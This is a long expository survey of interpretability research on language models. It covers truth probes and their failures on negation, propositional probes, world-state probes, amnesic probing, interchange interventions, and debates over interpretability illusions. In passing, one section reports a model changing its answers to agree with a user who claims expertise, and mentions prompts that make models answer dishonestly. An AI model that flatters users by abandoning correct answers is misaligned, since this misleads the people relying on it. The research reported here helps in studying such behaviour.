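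Here $h$ is an activation with the dataset's average subtracted. Unlike logistic regression, this method doesn't search for the best weights. Marks and Tegmark argue that if another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the overlap, which improves its accuracy but moves it away from the direction in which the model stores truth.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the distinction between true and false statements by itself. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights.

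A more serious rival explanation is that the probe detects probable text. After "The city of Paris is in", the word "France" is both likely and true. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for the statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. A probe that detected only probability would therefore get most of the negated statements wrong.

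### Why "not" breaks a truth probe

Early truth probes misclassified negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements to the training data, along with the affirmative version of every test statement, but the probes still did poorly.

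They concluded that the probes had found a property that merely accompanies truth in the training data. That property could be whether people commonly believe a statement, or whether the statement matches what many textbooks contain. Researchers can't remove every such proxy by collecting more data, because they can label only statements whose truth they already know. For those statements, truth and accepted opinion almost always coincide.

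Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to minimise

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two. The first term requires them to add up to 1, as they should for contradictory claims, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe that assigns 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it makes both terms zero and ignores truth completely. On LLaMA 30B, the probes satisfied the formula well but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In some layers, they had learned to separate affirmative sentences from negated ones.

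A probe can fail on negation even if the model represents truth. As an invented example, suppose an activation $h$ contains two numbers, one for truth and a larger one for whether the city and the country belong together. Training a probe on only the first two statements gives $\theta=(2,6)$, and the probe's score is $\theta\cdot h$.

| Statement | Truth | Association | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 3 | 20 |
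| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −3 | −20 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −3 | −16 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 3 | 16 |

The probe misclassifies both negated statements, although the first number alone is enough to classify every statement correctly. Training on all four statements would fix this, because the association cancels out and leaves $\theta=(2,0)$. The probe would also classify them correctly if the model represented truth with the larger number.

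Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two truth-related directions in language models. One follows truth whether or not a statement contains "not", and the other reverses under negation. Their classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. However, they studied only one layer of each model, and the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer.

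In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked that change through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both forms well. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one.

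These results help with a disagreement about what causes the failures. Bao and colleagues attribute them to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on none of six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute the failures to the probes, because negation did not hurt performance when they trained new probes on the negated statements. The choice of layer is a third possible cause. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, and might have had more success a few layers later.

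The transfer in later layers is good evidence of some abstraction. At least for simple facts about cities, Llama has by then combined the claim with the negation into a state that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements.

### Compound statements

Conjunction is in one respect an easier test than negation, though it looks harder. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was above 0.5 for every topic, though lower for "or" than for "and" on three of them. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred well to conjunctions.

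The model could produce these results without distinguishing "and" from "or". Suppose that its activation for a compound statement holds only the number of true parts, which can be 0, 1 or 2. "And" statements are true only at 2, so every true one ranks above every false one and the AUROC is 1. "Or" statements are false only at 0, so their AUROC is also 1. The two words differ only when exactly one part is true, and a test that scores them separately never compares those cases. (Negation has no such shortcut, since adding "not" reverses the ranking.)

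Probes for truth get worse when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements are also longer, and that they did not check whether the model could answer them correctly.

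The most surprising success was a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", which reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and conjoined statements about cities. A proxy tied to geography or to the word "not" can't explain this. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement, but the probe then read the activation just before the model's answer, so it may have detected the answer the model was about to give.

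Including such a question in the prompt also changes the truth direction itself. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise found that adding context changes the direction, especially when the context contradicts what the model learned in training. A truth direction found with one type of prompt might therefore fail to distinguish true statements from false ones with another.

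### Unfamiliar wording and other kinds of truth

A state that represents a proposition should persist when the wording changes. Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set. On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the wording became less predictable to the model, and translation lowered it more than its effect on predictability would suggest.

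The probes' decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. But when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether the statements were true, larger models handled unusual wording slightly better, which is a reason to doubt that the decline reflects only what the models know. Machine translation could also have introduced errors into some statements.

Haller and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to generate unusual ones automatically without changing the meaning. They trained a new probe for French, which shows whether truth is decodable in French. Propositional abstraction depends on whether the model uses a common state for English and French, and testing that would require a probe trained in English and tested in French.

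Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. The statements were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

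They did no better when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. The labels in this test counted true statements as lies, because the user expected falsehoods. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0, and a probe for whether the model does what the user expects should score near 1. The actual scores were near 0.55, which fits neither explanation.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists even where probes trained on one dataset miss it. The model may not use it, however. When Ying and colleagues moved activations in Llama-8B along the general direction, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, while moving them along directions specific to one kind of truth usually raised it. They suggest that the general direction may be only a mixture of the specific ones.

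*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) also gives a good alternative account of what a truth direction tracks, based on the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the following text better by assigning a higher probability to further falsehoods.

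To test this, they trained tiny models on sequences containing two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. Both facts were correct in 99% of the sequences, and random answers replaced them in the rest. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a direction that separated true sequences from false ones appeared only after about 7,500. The models used this direction to make less confident predictions after a false statement.

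In this small world, "true" means only that an answer is the usual one in the training data. If large language models work the same way, a truth direction would indicate whether a text agrees with most sources, and the model would use it to predict what kind of text comes next. This is close to the proxy that Levinstein and Herrmann proposed. A myth that most sources repeat would distinguish such agreement from truth, provided the model had enough other evidence to identify the myth as false.

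### Binding attributes to people

A perfect truth probe would give the same answer for "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", so its answer couldn't identify the proposition. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover the propositions. Their method should turn "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

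They began with separate linear probes for names, countries, occupations and foods. The occupation probe has one vector for each occupation, the average activation for that occupation minus the average over all occupations. The probe compares a new activation with each vector and outputs the best match, or nothing if no match is good enough. In the example, the probes identify Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist, but they don't show who has which job.

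For that, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that activations contain a part for the word and a part that links it to other words:

$$h_{\text{Greg}}=f_{\text{Greg}}+b_0\qquad h_{\text{nurse}}=f_{\text{nurse}}+b'_0$$

Laura and "physicist" have their own linking parts, $b_1$ and $b'_1$. The hard part is finding the directions in which $b_0$ matches $b'_0$ but not $b'_1$.

Feng and colleagues found them by erasing the links and looking for ways to restore them. They worked with sentences about where two people live. They moved the linking parts of both names to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they shifted the two names in opposite directions by a small vector $x$, and the two countries by a small vector $y$. $F(x,y)$ is the average probability that the model then gives to the correct countries.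 It starts at 0.5 and rises only if $x$ and $y$ are directions that the model treats as matching. The matrix of second derivatives

$$H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y)$$

collects this information for every pair of directions at once. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions, which they call the binding subspace.

In the last step, the method pairs each attribute with the name whose activation is most similar to the attribute's within the binding subspace. "Nurse" is paired with Greg, and since "nurse" is an occupation, the method outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

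Feng and colleagues fitted the probes to simple template sentences and tested them on new passages. Each passage contained six propositions, three about each of two people. GPT-3.5 had rewritten some of the passages as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The table shows the percentage of passages for which the output had all six propositions right. The overlap, in brackets, is the number of propositions that appear in both the output and the correct list divided by the number that appear in either.

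| Passages | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 (0.99) | 100 (1.00) |
| Stories | 55 (0.90) | 93 (0.98) |
| Stories in Spanish | 26 (0.78) | 40 (0.78) |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98 (0.99) | 7 (0.49) |

The same probes worked across wordings and languages in the story results, which is the kind of evidence on paraphrase that the truth probes lack. In the last row, the propositions can still be decoded when the model's answers no longer match them.

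These results depend on the binding subspace. When 50 random directions replaced it, the overlap on templates was 0.33. A method that recognised all six attributes but assigned them all to the same person would get exactly that score, because its propositions and the correct ones would have three in common out of nine in total. Swapping the linking parts of two names also made the model swap its answers. This worked with three people, although Feng and colleagues had found the subspace with two. Random directions did not have this effect, so the links are not just an artefact of the probe.

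Order of mention could still explain the result. The model might link the first name to the first job and the second name to the second job, without representing that each person does that job. Feng and colleagues found that the subspace partly reflects the order of the words. The subspace still matched people correctly in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", which rules out sentence boundaries as the cue but doesn't rule out order, because the countries are listed in the same order as the people. With three people, the similarity measure couldn't clearly separate the second from the third.

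The output also looks more like a proposition than the evidence justifies. The method takes the relation from the type of attribute and not from the verb, so it would still report WorksAs(Greg, nurse) for "Greg is not a nurse" if the model linked "Greg" to "nurse". It also could not represent "The lawyer saved the author", where both participants are people and the verb gives the relation between them. The experiment is strong evidence that a model links people to their attributes in a form that affects its answers, but the researchers supplied the relation needed to turn each link into a proposition.

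### States of the world

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied how language models represent situations that change over the course of a text. They further trained BART and T5 on descriptions of someone filling, mixing and draining beakers of coloured liquid, and on text from an adventure game. Linear probes could often recover the current state of a beaker or an object, even when the text never stated it. The information was mostly in the activations for the words that mentioned the object. When the researchers replaced one beaker's activations with those from another text, the model's continuations tended to fit that beaker's new state and the other beakers' original states.

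In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the board or the rules, yet it learned to predict legal moves. Nonlinear probes on its activations could classify each square as empty, black or white, while linear probes did much worse. When the researchers changed the activations to match a board with one disc changed, the model usually predicted moves that were legal on that board.

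Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the failure of the linear probes in 2023. The model stores whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the same black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Linear probes worked well when trained on "mine" and "yours" labels. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. The first researchers had found real information but described it by colour, while the model represents it relative to the current player. This fits the "used within another structure" explanation.

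The Othello result is better evidence than most probe results that a model computes a state and uses it, but it is limited evidence that language models represent propositions. A board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so the model can have separate room for every fact it needs. A language model can't have separate room for everything that English sentences can express. The Othello model was also trained only on Othello, and Jin and Rinard's robot experiment has the same limitation.

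### The truth of each part

Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, ask whether language models build the truth of a conjunction from the truth of its parts. They found that the truth of each part can be decoded independently of the truth of the whole. For example, "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false, but its first half is true. They also found that intervening on one part could affect the truth value of the whole.

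This is the most direct evidence so far against the view that language models have nothing like propositions. A model that stored only one truth value for each sentence could pass every truth test described above, but it could not distinguish a conjunction with one false part from a conjunction with two. Marro's review had no good result for propositions, but Li and colleagues found states that have their own truth values and contribute to the truth of a larger statement, which is part of what propositional abstraction requires.

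The effect of the intervention also fits a model that only counts how many parts are true. If the model computes "and", making the first part true should make the whole statement true only when the second part is already true. If it computes "or", making the first part true should change the result only when the second part is false. A model that counts would respond the same way in all four cases.

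## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

If a model uses the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", changing that information in its activations should change the choice. The choice should stay the same if the information is present but unused. Researchers test this mainly by removing the information or replacing it with information from another sentence.

### Removing a property

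Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the probe itself to find what to remove. A linear probe with weights $w$ responds only to the part of an activation $h$ that lies along $w$, so they subtracted that part:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Suppose each activation has two numbers and $w=(1,1)$. A plural subject gives $h=(3,1)$ and a singular one gives $(-1,-3)$, so $w\cdot h$ is 4 for the plural and −4 for the singular. Since $w\cdot w=2$, the formula subtracts $(2,2)$ from the first activation and adds $(2,2)$ to the second. Both become $(1,-1)$, so no probe can distinguish them.

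The effect on the output depends on the later layers. Suppose they produce "are" when a certain score is positive and "is" when it is negative.

| Score computed by the later layers | Plural, before | Singular, before | Either, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 (are) | −1 (is) | 1 (are) |
| First number minus second | 2 (are) | 2 (are) | 2 (are) |

The model in the first row now makes mistakes with singular subjects because it used the information. The model in the second row never used it, so nothing changes.

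The method can also mislead in this example. The first number might track a proxy, such as whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. The subtraction would still change the first number, so the output would change even if the model relied only on the proxy.

After removal, a new probe can often find the property in other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. With nothing removed, BERT was right 94% of the time because the word itself was part of the input. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions. All scores in the table are percentages.

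| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words, property removed | Correct words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
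| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing parts of speech did far more damage than the random control, and the mistakes were the kind expected from losing that information. In a version that hid the word from BERT, as in its training, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "final" instead of "a". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions leaves very little.

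To check for proxies, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra input and retrained its final step. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the labels were enough to make up for what the procedure had removed. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, which means the procedure had also removed other information.

Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer slightly improved its predictions for words it could see, which suggests that the information was present there but unused. When the word was hidden, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. They also found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property it detects, but they tested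 only six properties, which is too few to rule one out.

If removing a property from an early layer doesn't change the model's output, the result is hard to interpret. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

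The original removal procedure in amnesic probing can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two more precise methods. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than the original procedure did, so those results gave no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with the newer methods, and accuracy recovered better with them when the model received the correct labels.

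### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing a property can show that the model needs it, but reveals little about how the model uses it. An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might implement and a place in the network that might hold one of the algorithm's variables. They run the model on one input, the source, and copy the activation at that place into a run on another input, the base. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should match the algorithm's output on the base when that variable is set to its value from the source.

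A network might receive four symbols and have to answer "yes" if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does. One possible algorithm computes $L$, whether the left pair matches, and $R$, whether the right pair matches, and then answers "yes" if $L$ and $R$ are equal.

| Input | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | match | no match | no |
| Source: D E F F | no match | match | no |
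| Base with $L$ from the source | no match | no match | yes |

Both original answers are "no", but the correct answer after the swap is "yes", so copying the source's answer would fail the test. The same logic would distinguish a model that computes "and" from one that only counts true parts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M(b_n,s_n)=A(b_n,s_n)\big]$$

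Here $M(b_n,s_n)$ is the network's output for base $b_n$ after the swap from source $s_n$, $A(b_n,s_n)$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If the outputs match on all such interventions, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. Perfect agreement over many unrelated words would also be good evidence of causal systematicity, Davies's requirement that all the cases a rule covers have a common cause.

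A variable rarely occupies a few numbers of its own in the activation, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find variables that are spread out. The method learns a reversible alignment map $\phi$ that transforms the activation so that the variable is in a chosen set of numbers. It swaps those numbers and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to an ordinary activation. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, $\phi$ is linear, which assumes the variable corresponds to a set of directions in activation space.

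### When a state can be wrong

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines probes and interventions into a test of whether part of a model represents a property. The test's three criteria are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, much like the conditions in Millière and Buckner's account.

Harding's main example is hypothetical. BERT has been trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb.

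To test for information, the researcher trains a probe for parts of speech. If the suspicion is right, the probe should usually be accurate but predict "verb" from the activation for "waltzes". To test for use, the researcher alters the activations so that the probe becomes less certain about the part of speech, while probes for other properties keep their predictions. If BERT uses the information, its judgements should get worse. The researcher has to test this on sentences that BERT judges correctly, since removing the mistaken "verb" might improve its judgement of the sentence with "waltzes".

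To test for misrepresentation, the researcher shifts the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun", again changing nothing else. If misrepresentation caused the error, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it doesn't, misrepresenting the part of speech at that point in the model does not explain the error. A probe alone could not test this explanation, because it might output "verb" even if BERT represents the word as a noun.

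Leaving everything else alone is the hard part. Harding suggests searching for a new activation $h'$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_Z,\,g_Z(h')\big)+\sum_{Y\neq Z}\lambda_Y\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g_Y(h),\,g_Y(h')\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $p_Z$ is the correct label and $g_Z$ is the probe for the property under test. The first term pushes that probe's output towards "noun". The other terms, each weighted by $\lambda_Y$, penalise any change in the outputs of the probes $g_Y$ for other properties.

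Researchers can only approximate the ideal version of this test, which covers every other property and every plausible way that later layers might read the part of speech. Harding accepts that if no intervention can change one property without changing another, there may be no fact about which of them the model represents.

Swapping activations instead requires two sentences that differ in only one property, which are hard to find outside simple templates. The source activation may also misrepresent the property. Finally, copying an activation from another sentence shows what BERT would do if it represented "waltzes" the way it represented a word in that sentence, which may not be the correct way to represent "waltzes".

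### Many explanations for one small network

Even if an explanation passes a causal test perfectly, others may pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps, for example:

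$$(a\lor b)\land\neg(a\land b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(a\land\neg b)\lor(\neg a\land b)$$

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit, meaning every subset of the network that connects the inputs to the output, by deleting the rest of the network. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each of these circuits as logical operations consistent with their activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

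In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where its variables passed every interchange test. They tried only two algorithms by hand, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 possible placements between them.

These totals partly exaggerate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different units. That difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network computes $a\land b$. But the two algorithms also differed in their intermediate steps, and interchange accuracy could not distinguish them.

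As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. This suggests that there were many explanations partly because the networks' task was so simple. XOR has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there are few swaps on which a wrong algorithm could fail, while language offers many more. But a richer task doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

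Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and giving causal evidence that the excluded parts don't matter. They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict and control the network's behaviour, and that several explanations can do this.

### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

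Méloux and colleagues looked for each variable in particular units. If the alignment map $\phi$ is learned instead, the number of possible explanations can grow without limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

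The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also rely on the second assumption to argue that activations contain as much information as the sentence. Together, the second and third assumptions allow $\phi$ to work roughly like a lookup table. Because the activation identifies the input, $\phi$ can convert each swapped combination into whichever activation leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

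Such a map exists in theory, but training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs of symbols, the most flexible map reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Mary and John went out. John gave the book to", where the answer is the name that isn't repeated. The proposed variable was the order of the names. Models of every size reached 100% interchange accuracy with random weights, although they couldn't do the task.

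Linear maps were more informative. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map's score rose with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

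Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps therefore makes the test much harder to pass, but it requires assuming that the model stores the variable linearly, which the test can't check. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one, which is similar to the problem in the debate about how powerful a probe should be.

Testing on new material avoids that assumption. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. A map that acts as a lookup table for familiar names fails on new ones. Researchers can also check the method on networks with random weights, as they do for probes.

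### Patches that act through an inactive pathway

A linear map tested on new names can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction, in which the base activation $h_b$ takes the source's value along a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h'=h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x,0,x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output always equals the value of the third.

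Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so $h_b=(1,0,1)$ and $h_s=(5,0,5)$. Let $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two units that do nothing. The formula gives

$$h'=(1,0,1)+(2,2,0)=(3,2,1)$$

and the output is $2\times2+1=5$, exactly as if the swap had replaced the input. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap passes this difference to the second unit, which can affect the output but normally never changes. Swapping either unit alone has no effect.

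Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. Earlier research had traced how this model tracks the position of the repeated name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the activation at the last token, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The same research had found that the feed-forward network in layer 8, which processes each token separately, contributes almost nothing to this task.

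Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to control the position. The table shows the percentage by which three kinds of swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 the model has no preference on average, and above 100 it prefers the wrong name.

| Place in layer 8 | Learned direction | Learned direction, minus the part later steps can't read | Everything at that place |
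|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8.0 |
| Full activation after the layer | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping all of the network's activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues had tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, so its effect was not limited to the examples used to find it. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones.

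In the full activation, all three swaps had similar effects. The direction learned there was also close to the one the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to it, as expected from the earlier research. These results are much better evidence that the model itself uses the direction.

The effect also helps explain Hase and colleagues' finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with changes along a single direction. These changes had almost no effect without the part of that direction that later steps can't read.

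In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the proposed check may reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation is useful if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour, whatever pathway it acts through.

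The first objection has some merit, and Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded it. We can describe the tiny network's hidden units using different axes, so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the input. Nothing in that network makes one description more correct than the other. In GPT-2, however, the same change of axes would have to mix the feed-forward network with activations outside it, which are separate parts of the model.

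The argument about usefulness is sound for someone who wants to control a model's output. Interpreting a probe result, however, requires knowing what the model does when nobody intervenes. The direction in the feed-forward network can change GPT-2's answer, but the −8% from swapping everything there suggests that GPT-2 doesn't normally use that part to keep track of the names.

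## Experiments that would separate the explanations

All six explanations predict that the invented probe for singular and plural subjects will score about 92%. They differ in what they predict for five further tests:

- Random weights: train the same probe on a network that keeps the trained embeddings but has random layers above them.
- Invented words: try the original probe on sentences like "The snades to the blick".
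- New wording: try it on unfamiliar constructions in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, like "The keys that opened the cabinet".
- Removal: delete what the probe reads from the activation, and compare the damage with that from deleting random directions.
- Swapping: copy the subject's number from "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet", which calls for "were", into "Today the key to the cabinet", which calls for "is".

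| Explanation | Random weights | Invented words | New wording | Removal | Verb after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the probe | same score | score falls | score falls | no more than random directions | is |
| Inherited from the input | same score | holds if word endings show number | score falls | depends on later layers | depends on later layers |
| Proxy (nearest noun) | same score | holds if word endings show number | score falls | depends on later layers | is |
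| Present but unused | lower score | holds | holds | none | is |
| Used within another structure (verb forms) | lower score | holds | holds | weaker preference for the right verb | were, or a mixture |
| Used as the theory says | lower score | holds | holds | errors in number but not tense | are |

The random-weight test separates the theory from probe learning, inheritance and the nearest-noun proxy. It detects this proxy only because the probe reads the nearest noun's token. If the model had learned to compute a proxy, the trained network would score higher than the random one, as the theory also predicts, and the researcher would need new wording to detect the proxy. Invented words mainly separate the theory from probe learning, since the "s" in "snades" may still reveal the number. Removal separates the theory from the explanation that the information is present but unused. Swapping does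 this too, and also separates the theory from the proxy and the verb-form structure. If the probe passes the new-wording test and the swap produces "are", only the theory fits both results.

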